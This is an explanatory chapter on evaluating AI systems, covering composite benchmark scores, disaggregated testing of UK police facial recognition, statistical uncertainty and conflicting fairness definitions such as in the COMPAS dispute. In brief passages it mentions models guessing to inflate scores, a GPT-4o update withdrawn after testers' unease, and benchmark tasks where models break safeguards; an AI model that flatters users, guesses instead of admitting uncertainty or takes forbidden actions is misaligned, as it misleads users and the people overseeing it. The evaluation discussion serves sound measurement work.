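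The case for a single score is stronger than these examples suggest. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm acknowledges that the index has limitations but considers it more useful for comparing language models than any other metric. The firm tests every model under the same conditions, so a buyer can compare rival companies' models without relying on their advertising.

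A single score fixed in advance also makes poor results harder to excuse, because a developer with twenty metrics can almost always find one that improved and publicize it. Scores make progress visible too. Without a published hallucination rate, few people outside OpenAI would have known that GPT-6 Astra guessed so much less than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anyone who has to choose one model has to weigh its strengths against its weaknesses. If a hospital picks the model that misses fewer patients over the one that raises fewer false alarms, it has weighted the two mistakes against each other, even if nobody wrote the weights down. The total cost in the benefits example is also a single score, but it is better than accuracy because somebody chose k deliberately and can be asked to defend that choice.

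Published weights can still be hard to interpret. The Intelligence Index gives 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and only 5% to avoiding hallucination, yet guessing can lower a model's score. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its hallucination rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to half of the 40 questions it didn't get right. It earns 6 index points for accuracy and 2.5 for avoiding hallucination. If it instead guesses on the 20 it declined and gets half of them right, its accuracy rises to 70% but its hallucination rate rises to 100%. It then earns 7 points and 0, a loss of 1.5. The same index also gives 10% to HLE-Diamond, which marks answers only as right or wrong, so guessing there can raise a score but never lower it.

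An average can also hide a decline. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on the Intelligence Index but 14 points lower on SWE-Atlas-QnA, a coding test outside the index, because it was more likely to leave out key facts.

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics without combining them into one number, because several measures are harder to game at once. The law firm Clifford Chance, for example, stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring and the quality of work.

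Using several metrics helps only if they don't all miss the same problems. A set of metrics all computed from cost would still have missed the racial gap in the health-cost algorithm. The survey of English patients was useful because it did not depend on the hospitals' own records and hospitals had no target to meet on it.

For the same reason, Thomas and Uminsky want qualitative evidence, such as interviews with users, alongside the numbers. They quote the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that developers can't know in advance everything users will experience, and so can't know which metrics would capture it. The testers' unease about GPT-4o was evidence of this kind. It pointed to a problem OpenAI had no metric for, but it was unlikely to outweigh several sets of results that looked good.

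Qualitative evidence is open to abuse as well. A manager can cite a tester's misgivings to reject an unwelcome result, or ignore them to keep a welcome one. An organisation could keep many of the advantages of a single score by deciding before testing which score will rank the models, which limits a model must meet whatever its score, and who may stop a release because of qualitative evidence. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block releases over qualitative warnings even when user trials looked good.

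Some benchmarks already build such limits into a single score. AutomationBench-AA, another part of the Intelligence Index, gives models office tasks in simulated business software. A model that breaks any of a task's safeguards scores zero for that task, however much of the work it finished. Good work therefore can't make up for a forbidden action, but this only covers actions the designers thought to forbid. Artificial Analysis (2026) now uses private test questions for 60% of the index, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. Keeping the questions private doesn't help if they leave out what matters to the people affected by the model's decisions.

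## Measuring performance group by group

To find out whether its fraud model treats older claimants worse than younger ones, a benefits office has to compute each metric separately for the two groups, which is called disaggregated evaluation. The arithmetic is easy, but *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas et al., 2021) argues that the results depend on many choices by the evaluator, which also affect the people whose data the evaluation uses.

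Much current practice goes back to *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Overall, the programs were right 88% to 94% of the time. The error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but 21% to 35% for darker-skinned women. All three companies soon released new versions with far lower error rates for darker-skinned women.

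### The choices an evaluator makes

British police use a face-search program on the Police National Database, which holds intelligence shared between forces. An officer submits a photograph of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera, and the program returns the most similar faces from about 19 million custody photographs, which police take after an arrest. Forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the interior ministry. The National Physical Laboratory, the government's measurement institute, tested the program for the Home Office and published the results by group in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The table sets out the main choices in such an evaluation and how the laboratory made them.

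| Choice | Question | In the police test |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Who suffers if the system is wrong? | People whose photographs are in the database |
| Groups | Whom should the evaluator compare? | Women and men, four age bands, three ethnic groups, and women and men within each ethnic group |
| Metric | Which mistakes matter? | Failing to return the right person, and returning the wrong one |
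| Threshold | At what setting does the system run? | Five settings from 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Data | Whose records should the test use? | 401 recruited test subjects, plus about 180,000 custody photographs |
| Uncertainty | How much could be chance? | Standard errors and significance tests |

An evaluation starts with the people affected because the choice of metric depends on them. An evaluator who cared only about catching offenders would measure how often the program identified the right person, and would not learn how often it identified an innocent one.

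### One program at five thresholds

The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in the database. With no threshold, the program put the right photograph first in all but three searches (99.91%), so there was practically no difference between groups.

That result doesn't measure how the program handles people who are not in the database. With no threshold, the program always returns its closest matches, so every search for such a person produces a list of strangers. The laboratory ran another 3,914 searches with the person's own photograph left out of the database. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return at least one face scoring above the threshold. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person.

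| Threshold | True positives, everyone | True positives, Black men | False positives, White | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 83.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 95.3% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
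| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The size of the gap depends on the threshold and on whether the gap is expressed as a ratio or a difference. At 0.8, a search for a Black woman was about 250 times as likely to produce a false match as a search for a White person. At 0.7, it was only six times as likely, but the difference between the two false-match rates grew from 10 percentage points to 60. Anyone who reported only the ratio could present the lower threshold as an improvement.

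The metric also affects which group looks worst off. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the program found only 83% of the Black men who were in the database, compared with 99% of the Asian men. At 0.8 it found nearly all the Black men, and their false positive rate was 0.4%.

An evaluation should therefore include the threshold that people actually use. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, have refused to disclose it. But the Home Office wrote that, at the police's setting, the program returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the program reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower. If the Home Office's figure is right, the police use a threshold at which the table shows large gaps between groups.

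False positive rates also depend on the size of the database, because every extra photograph is another chance to find a lookalike. The national database is about 105 times as large as the one in the test. If every stranger's photograph had the same small, independent chance of matching, a false positive rate of 0.2% in the test would become

1 − (1 − 0.002)^105 ≈ 19%

The true increase would probably be smaller, because some faces have many lookalikes and others have almost none. But a threshold that looks safe in the test may still produce many false matches in a national search.

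### Who bears a false match

A false match harms the person whose face the program returns, not the person in the submitted photograph, who may well be the burglar. Most of the returned faces belong to the same group as the submitted one, so the rates above are a rough guide to who is at risk, but counting the returned people directly is more accurate.

The National Physical Laboratory did this for several mixes of searches, including one that matched the ethnicity and gender of people arrested in England and Wales. The table converts the laboratory's percentages into the number of times someone from each group would wrongly be the top match in 1,000 searches for people not in the database.

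| Group | Share of arrests | No threshold | Threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 470 | 38 |
| White women | 13% | 160 | 18 |
| Black men | 9% | 100 | 21 |
| Asian men | 7% | 190 | 35 |
| Black women | 1% | 40 | 12 |
| Asian women | 0.7% | 40 | 5 |

Asian men account for 7% of arrests but 27% of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.7. Removing the threshold lowers their share to 19%, but gives every group, including Asian men, several times as many false matches. An evaluator needs to look at the number of people harmed in each group as well as each group's share of the harm, because someone who compared only the shares might prefer to have no threshold.

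These figures don't forecast how the program will perform in police searches. The test database held equal numbers of people from all six groups, which the national one presumably does not, and officers see a list of candidates instead of only the top one. The laboratory also noted that the mix of people the police search for can affect the result more than the program's own bias does.

A false match led police to arrest Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer of South Asian heritage from Southampton. *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that police held him for almost ten hours over a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away, where he had never been. He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day, and said the suspect looked about ten years younger than him and had no beard. Thames Valley Police conceded that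 the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but maintained that it was lawful because officers had compared the images themselves.

### How the police raised the threshold and lowered it again

Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the program was more likely to return false matches in searches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the Chiefs' Council then ordered forces to use a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. In its documents, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias, but described "a significant negative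 impact on operational effectiveness".

Whether the police lost much depends on how many of the missing matches were correct. Let m be the share of searches for people who are in the database. Then:

share with a potential match = m × true positive rate + (1 − m) × false positive rate

Suppose the higher threshold was 0.9 and the program did as well as it had in the laboratory. There would be no false positives, so m would be 0.14 / 0.919, or about 15%. Under the old threshold, only about 15 of every 56 searches with a potential match would have been for someone in the database. The other 41 would have returned only innocent people. On these assumptions, raising the threshold removed many bad leads and few good ones.

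But the laboratory used clear photographs with the eyes about 200 pixels apart, whereas police often submit stills from security cameras, dashcams and doorbells. The right person tends to score lower when the picture is poor, so the higher threshold may have discarded many correct matches too. The program is clearly useful to the police, since Home Office tests had found that an upgrade in 2021 increased correct matches sevenfold. A count of potential matches includes innocent people as well as real offenders, but the council could have settled the argument by following up a sample of the lost matches to see which were right.

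Forces also argued that the bias posed little risk because trained people make the final decision. The laboratory did not test this human check, so its results are not evidence for or against the argument. One reason to doubt it is that the program picks out the faces most like the suspect's, which leaves officers with the hardest comparisons. Another is a case in *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026), in which South Wales Police wrongly arrested a Black man who had appeared 32nd in a list of candidates. In the laboratory's searches, the right person never ranked below second. The right person could rank lower if the photograph were poor, but ranking 32nd is weak grounds for an arrest.

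By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the national database. Police arrested Choudhury two months later. It isn't known how many people police have questioned because of a false match, and those people may never learn that a program suggested them.

The results also took a long time to reach people who might have acted on them. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had only just heard about the bias, more than a year after police chiefs did. The office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

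The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and the inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, describes them. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. In some cases officers relied too heavily on a possible match without making enough other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, and kept custody photographs they should have deleted. The 74% is higher than the 56% from before the brief change, which suggests that the police still use a low threshold.

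The Home Office has bought a replacement program, which it planned to test in police work in early 2026. In April, Wilding reported that the department was confident bias would no longer be an issue. The government has since announced a law on police use of the technology and a new oversight body in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

### What a test of 60 women can show

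The laboratory searched for each test subject about ten times, using different photographs, so the 9.9% figure for Black women comes from about 590 searches for 60 people. These results are not independent, because a woman who closely resembles someone in the database will probably trigger a false match in several of her photographs. If the laboratory had searched for each woman once and six searches had produced a false match, the rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 20%.

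| How one treats the data | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 590 independent searches | 1.2 points | 7.5% to 12% |
| The laboratory's own standard error | 2.6 points | 5% to 15% |
| 60 women, one search each | 3.9 points | 5% to 20% |

The laboratory's standard error is about twice what independent searches would give, presumably because the laboratory averaged each woman's results before comparing groups. The 590 searches therefore give about as much information as 130 independent ones. Such a large standard error also suggests that a few women accounted for most of the false matches, while many had none.

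The rate for White subjects is even less certain, at least in relative terms. A rate of 0.04% in about 1,600 searches is roughly one false match. Wilding and Boffey accurately report that the program produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women at some settings, but one more false match for a White woman would have cut that ratio by about half. The two rates would still have differed by nearly 10 percentage points, so the difference is the more reliable figure to quote.

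An observed rate of zero is uncertain too. If none of n independent people triggers a false match, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 / n, which is 5% for 60 women. So the absence of false positives at a threshold of 0.9 is good news, but it doesn't prove that Black women face no risk at that threshold.

An evaluator who compares many groups will also find some differences by chance. The laboratory made six main comparisons of false positive rates, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives a stricter limit of 0.8%. Under that limit, the overall gap between women and men (p = 0.025) would no longer be statistically significant, but the gaps between Black women and Black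 men (p < 0.001), between ethnic groups and between age groups still would be.

More often, small samples cause the opposite problem by making real differences look like chance. The laboratory counted a system as equitable if the variation between groups was not statistically significant, so a system was more likely to pass if the test included fewer people. At a threshold of 0.85, for example, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women, and the laboratory considered the variation too small to assess as significant.

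This matters for the replacement program, which the Home Office describes as usable "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The old program also had no significant demographic variation in false positives at 0.85. A more informative report would give the largest difference between groups that the test could not rule out, so that readers could judge whether it would be acceptable.

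### Combinations of groups

The 5.5% rate for Black subjects is an average of two very different rates, 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The problem did not affect women in general. White women had a rate of 0.1%, and Asian women had a lower rate than Asian men (3.0% against 5.3%, a difference that could be chance). An evaluator who checked gender and ethnicity only separately would have found both gaps but would not have known that Black women were the group most at risk.

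Age probably matters as well. People aged 21 to 29 had a false positive rate of 5.2%, compared with 0.1% for those over 41. The sample is likely too small to give a reliable rate for a group such as Black women in their twenties, because combining four age bands, three ethnic groups and two genders gives 24 groups, with an average of 16 people in each. Another 24 test subjects, whose ethnicity was mixed or other, had no separate result.

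The number of independent people needed to estimate a rate p to within a margin d is roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

An evaluator needs about 860 people to estimate a rate of 10% to within 2 percentage points. Doing that for all 24 groups would take more than 20,000 people. Few organisations will pay for such a test, so most have to decide which combinations matter most. They can reasonably start with the groups most exposed to the system or those that would suffer most from its mistakes.

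Recruiting equal numbers of people from each group also helps. Black women make up about 1% of people arrested, so a random sample of 401 would have included about four. The laboratory's sample had 60 because the original study had set out to balance the groups.

When groups are small, statisticians sometimes use a multilevel model, which pulls each group's estimate towards those of related groups. This makes the estimates less erratic, and it works well if the groups are alike. But such a model could have pulled the rate for Black women down towards the much lower rates for Black men and White women, hiding part of the problem.

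### Groups that nobody listed

Some groups that a system serves badly aren't demographic groups. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, but only 0.77 for those who didn't. The untreated patients most needed the diagnosis, but they were a minority of the test cases, so the overall AUC was still fairly high.

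An evaluator can look for such groups by recording more about each case, such as the camera, the lighting or the hospital, and training a simple model to predict where the main system will be wrong. The evaluator can also group similar errors and ask someone who knows the subject what the errors have in common. Either way, the evaluator should check any pattern on new cases, because in a search through 100 subgroups with no real problem, about five will look significantly worse than the rest at the 5% level.

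Both methods can only find patterns in what the test recorded. The police test recorded gender, age and ethnicity, but people who were arrested and never charged also face a particular risk. Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because officers had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. A judge had ruled in 2012 that the police were unlawfully keeping photographs of people released without charge, yet Wilding reports that in 2021 the biometrics commissioner, an independent watchdog, found forces still keeping most custody images indefinitely. These people are at risk because they are in the database, not because their faces are more likely to be falsely matched, so testing accuracy by ethnicity would not reveal the risk.

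Complaints are another way to find an unlisted group. Choudhury thought he and the suspect had little in common except brown skin and curly hair. If other people complained of matches that seemed to be based on hair, that would be a reason to test whether hair affects the results. But Wilding and Booth report that an officer told Choudhury there was no need to raise his case "as part of wider organisational learning", because the technology was already under review.

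### When demographic data are missing or sensitive

Many organisations don't know the ethnicity, disability or religion of the people their models assess. They may never have asked, or the law may restrict what they can collect. Without this data, unfair treatment is hard to detect. Researchers could find the racial gap in the health-cost algorithm only because the hospital had recorded patients' race.

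The most direct solution is to ask people which groups they belong to, explain why, and keep their answers away from anyone who makes decisions about them. But some people will refuse, and those with the most reason to distrust the organisation may refuse most often. If the model also makes more mistakes about those people, the evaluation will understate the harm.

Another option is to guess, for example by estimating ethnicity from a person's surname and address. Wrong guesses mix the groups together and usually make the gap look smaller. Suppose a fraction a of the people labelled as group A really belong to it, as do a fraction b of those labelled as group B. If mislabelled people have the same error rate as the rest of their true group, then

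measured gap = (a − b) × true gap

If a is 80%, b is 10%, and the model wrongly flags 10% of group A and 2% of group B, the measured rates will be 8.4% and 2.8%. The gap will look like 5.6 percentage points instead of 8. An evaluator who knows a and b can correct for this, but the assumption may fail because people with distinctive surnames may live in different places from others in their group and be treated differently by the model. The estimated gap could then be too large or too small. Guessing people's groups also creates sensitive records about them without their consent.

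For some purposes, other people's perceptions are a better measure than self-description. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled photographs by skin type because a camera responds to skin, not to how people describe their ethnicity. The police test used people's own descriptions, so its results are easy to compare with census and arrest figures, but they can't show whether skin tone, facial features or something else accounts for the difference between groups.

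A separate test with recruited subjects avoids collecting new data about everyone the system affects. The 401 subjects in the police test, who came from acting agencies and the police cadets, gave informed consent. The Metropolitan Police kept the key linking names to test data so that the subjects could still exercise their legal rights over their data. But a realistic test also needed a large database of other people, so the National Physical Laboratory used custody photographs of about 116,000 people.

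Publishing the results can expose people too. If only three people in a small town belong to a group, its error rate may reveal what happened to each of them. Organisations often withhold figures for very small groups to protect their members' privacy, but this makes it harder for those people to prove that a system treats them badly. An outside auditor with access to the full data could check these groups and publish a warning without the numbers.

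## What a difference between groups does and does not show

The gap in the police face-search test is hard to defend because it left some innocent people at much greater risk than others. Many other gaps are harder to judge. Groups often differ in health, income or how closely the police watch them, and when they do, even a model that makes the best possible use of its data will usually do worse for one group on some metric. Researchers have also proposed several definitions of fairness, and a model can rarely satisfy them all.

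### Four definitions of fairness

Suppose a court uses a model to flag defendants who are likely to be arrested again. The table gives four common definitions of a fair model.

| Definition | What must be equal across groups | In the court example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of people flagged | The model flags the same share of Black and White defendants |
| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates | Among people who will not be rearrested, Black and White defendants are equally likely to get a flag, and likewise among people who will |
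| Predictive parity | Precision | Flagged Black and White defendants are equally likely to be rearrested |
| Calibration within groups | Agreement between scores and observed frequencies | Of the defendants who score 0.3, about 30% are rearrested in each group |

In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) associate equalized odds with defendants' viewpoint. A defendant who will stay out of trouble wants the same chance of avoiding a flag as others who will, whatever their group. Predictive parity suits the judge, who sees the flag but doesn't know what the defendant will do, and wants a flag to indicate the same risk in every group. Demographic parity does not depend on what defendants go on to do, which can be an advantage if the recorded outcome has label bias or the inequality behind it is unjust.

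Calibration is best checked on a graph. If a model overestimates every risk by 5 percentage points in one group and underestimates every risk by 5 points in another, the average size of the error is the same in both. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* therefore recommends a separate calibration plot for each group alongside any summary figure.

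### Why the definitions conflict

Rearranging the earlier formula for precision shows how a group's false positive rate (FPR) depends on its base rate (p), precision (PPV) and true positive rate (TPR):

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. In this invented example, both groups have 1,000 members, and precision and the true positive rate are both 0.6:

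| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will be rearrested | 400 (40%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correctly flagged | 240 | 120 |
| Mistakenly flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Will not be rearrested | 600 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 27% | 10% |

The court could lower group A's false positive rate to 10% and keep precision at 0.6, but the model would then flag only 90 of the 400 people in group A who will be rearrested. Or the court could accept different precision in the two groups, in which case a flagged person's chance of rearrest would depend on their group.

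The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. Unless one of these conditions holds, a model that is calibrated within groups cannot have average scores that match across groups both for people who will be rearrested and for people who won't.

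Demographic parity doesn't avoid the problem. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates, the difference in the share flagged is

(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR)

When base rates differ between groups, a model can satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity only if its true and false positive rates are equal, which makes it no better than chance. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) therefore concludes that satisfying both requires selecting people at random. Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration, so every pair among demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration is incompatible, as *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier results.

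### The COMPAS dispute

This result came out of an argument about COMPAS, the American risk score. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted any score above "low" as a prediction of rearrest within two years. Its results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants were:

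| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that precision was about the same for both groups, and its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. Other researchers found that the scores were also calibrated.

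Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the formula above and showed that both sides' findings could be true at once. Because the base rates differed, a score with equal precision had to have unequal error rates. But the formula makes only part of the gap inevitable. The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants, and it would still have been 1.63 times as high if precision and the true positive rate had been equal. The rest of the gap came mainly from the higher true positive rate for Black defendants, which their slightly higher precision partly offset.

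The gap can be harmful even though it has a mathematical explanation. Suppose a higher-risk score added a year to a defendant's sentence. Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants would then serve on average 0.21 years longer than White defendants (45% minus 23%, before rounding), or about 11 weeks. Differences in criminal history did not account for the gap, because after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher-risk score in this group were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

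If false positive rates had been equal and precision had stayed at the White level for Black defendants, COMPAS would have missed about 70% of the Black defendants who were rearrested, up from 28%. Chouldechova thought it better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ. A court could do that by setting a different threshold for each group, but would then treat some people with the same estimated risk differently because of race.

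ProPublica's data also contained an error, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrected the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes precision but has little effect on the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands. A more serious problem is that rearrest is only a proxy for reoffending. Chouldechova warned that comparisons like these may be misleading if the police catch offenders at different rates in different groups.

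### Why even the best possible model performs unequally

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that a performance gap between groups is not a reliable sign that a model is unfair, even with unlimited, representative data, though evaluators often treat any gap as one. They consider the best possible model, which gives every person the true risk for people with the same recorded features.

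Suppose two districts each have 1,000 asthma patients. In both, 50% of patients with severe asthma and 10% of those with mild asthma will go to hospital next year. District A lies beside a motorway and has more patients with severe asthma. The model scores patients by severity, and nurses visit those with severe asthma.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe and mild cases | 500 and 500 | 100 and 900 |
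| Will go to hospital | 300 | 140 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 86% |
| True positive rate | 83% | 36% |
| False positive rate | 36% | 6% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |

The model seems worse for district A by accuracy and for district B by true positive rate, but it treats patients with the same severity alike, and severity is its only input. To lower district A's false positive rate to 6%, the hospital would have to stop visiting about five in six of district A's severe patients while still visiting all of district B's. Since a false positive here is a visit that a patient turned out not to need, this would leave district A, the sicker district, worse off. If a flag led to jail, a false positive rate of 36% would be much more troubling.

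The model is the best possible only for the features it has. Records of past attacks might help it find the 90 patients with mild asthma in district B who will need hospital care. A gap between the groups can therefore be a good reason to collect more data, even if the model uses its existing data perfectly.

Many people seem to accept that some gaps between groups have causes that are not unfair. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about a hypothetical medical model that performed differently across groups. Participants did not equate fairness with equal statistics, and their judgements depended partly on what they believed had caused the differences.

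### Four ways in which groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues distinguish four simple kinds of difference between groups. The last column of the table describes the best possible model without group membership as an input.

| Difference | What it means | Example | Performance by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Features differ, but people with the same features have the same risk | Severe asthma is more common in one district, but equally dangerous in both | Calibrated, but error rates usually differ |
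| Outcome shift | Features are alike, but people with the same features have different risks | Asthma is equally severe in two districts, but unrecorded damp in one makes attacks more likely | Miscalibrated, and error rates usually differ |
| Label shift | The outcome is more common in one group, but cases look the same in both | Flu is more common in one town, with the same symptoms | Miscalibrated, but error rates are equal |
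| Presentation shift | The outcome is equally common, but cases look different | A rash is equally common in two groups but harder to see on darker skin | Miscalibrated, and error rates usually differ |

Suppose two towns differ only in how common flu is, which is an example of label shift. A cough is more likely to mean flu in the town where flu is more common. A model that doesn't use the town as a feature underestimates the risk there and overestimates it in the other town, but its true and false positive rates are the same in both. Adding the town as a feature makes the model calibrated in both towns, but its error rates will then generally differ between them. An evaluator who compared only error rates would think the better model was less fair.

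Real groups often differ in several of these ways at once. Pfohl and colleagues also study combinations of these differences, and they find no setting in which the best possible model guarantees equal performance on every metric.

### Checking what explains a gap

To find out whether a particular difference explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues compare each group's result with a weighted result for the whole population. In the asthma example, the model is right about 50% of severe cases and 90% of mild ones. Half of district A's patients have severe asthma, so the evaluator weights the whole population to have the same mix:

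0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

This equals district A's actual accuracy. The same calculation for district B gives 86%, so severity explains the whole gap. If district A's accuracy had been 60%, the other 10 percentage points would have needed another explanation.

An evaluator comparing groups has to decide what to match them on. Matching on features works under covariate shift. Matching on the outcome works under label shift if the model doesn't use group membership. In other cases, neither is enough. The evaluator can instead match on scores, which tests whether the same score means the same risk in every group.

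The researchers tried this on simulated data, with 50,000 cases for training and 20,000 for testing in each setting, and the results generally agreed with the theory. They then used census survey records from California, grouping people by race and ethnicity, to predict whether a worker earned more than $50,000 and whether a low-income person had public health insurance. In these records, 50% of White workers and 20% of Hispanic workers earned more than $50,000.

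For income, features such as education, occupation and hours worked explained a good deal of the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions only slightly. For insurance, the features generally did not explain the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. Something missing from the features seems to affect who has insurance and to differ between groups. The method can't identify the missing factor, and the true causes behind the data are unknown.

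A bad model can also pass this check. If the asthma model flagged only mild cases, its accuracy would be 30% in district A, but it would also be 30% in any population with the same mix of severity, so severity would still appear to explain the result. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend weighted evaluation in addition to ordinary group results. They want evaluators to use knowledge of the subject to choose what to match, and to state their assumptions about causes so that others can dispute them.

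Explaining a gap also does not excuse it. The motorway may be the reason district A has more severe asthma, but the evaluation takes that difference as given. The approach assumes that accurate predictions for every group serve fairness, which the researchers say nobody should take for granted.

### When equal results hide a bias

The records used to test a model may leave people out. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of the people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of the people with the outcome in the first group and 25% in the second. This could happen if many patients who fell ill went to a different hospital, and a larger share did so in the second group.

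Suppose some patients in each group have the same features and the same true risk of 40%. The recorded risks would be

first group: (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 29%

second group: (0.4 × 0.25) / (0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 17%

A model that learned these records perfectly would give equally ill patients different scores. If the hospital checked the model against the same records, it would look calibrated in both groups. The hospital can't detect this problem from ordinary or weighted group results without outside knowledge of who is missing.

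If records had gone missing based only on features or group membership, the best model using both would still have worked for the full population. Problems arise when a record's chance of appearing in the data depends on the outcome, and they are worse when that dependence differs between groups.

Trying to repair the data can also hide a gap. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues in which hiring data was resampled to give groups equal base rates. The result seemed fair on traditional measures, but data from an audit study still showed an absolute disparity of about 10%. In audit studies, researchers typically send employers applications that differ only in the applicant's group, so the findings don't depend on an employer's own records.

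### A study of disagreeing metrics

In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) tried to measure how much fairness metrics conflict when applied to the same system. The study used FaceNet, a face-recognition model, to decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs had no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names (A–F, G–L, M–R and S–Z).

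Alsayed then calculated a "Fairness Disagreement Index". For each pair of metrics, the index averages how much they differ in the groups' values (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and in the groups' ranks. Zero means perfect agreement, and Alsayed considers anything above 1 substantial disagreement. FaceNet's index fell from 1.14 to 1.10 as the threshold rose from 0.20 to 0.28. The index for a second model, ArcFace, ranged from 1.05 to 0.99.

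These figures are weak evidence of real disagreement. The paper gives the following results at one threshold:

| Names | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–F | 90% | 5% | 3% |
| G–L | 88% | 6% | 4% |
| M–R | 85% | 8% | 5% |
| S–Z | 83% | 10% | 6% |

All three metrics put the groups in the same order from best to worst. But the index formula, as printed, doesn't account for the fact that high accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad. The formula gives about 0.91 for these results when groups are ranked by value, but 0.02 if accuracy is first converted into an error rate. Some of the reported disagreement may therefore come from how the index works.

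The study reports that as the threshold rose, the gap in false positive rates approached zero while the gap in false negative rates approached one. That would be a real conflict, but elsewhere the paper describes the false negative gap as low and stable. Initials are also a poor substitute for demographic groups. COMPAS is much better evidence that metrics can disagree, because its figures concern real groups and the formula explains the conflict.

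### Justifying a choice of metric

*Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) argues that even if an evaluator reports every metric and leaves the choice to others, somebody still has to decide whether the results are acceptable. If a bank's model has equal approval rates but unequal false positive rates, reporting more metrics doesn't determine whether the bank should use it.

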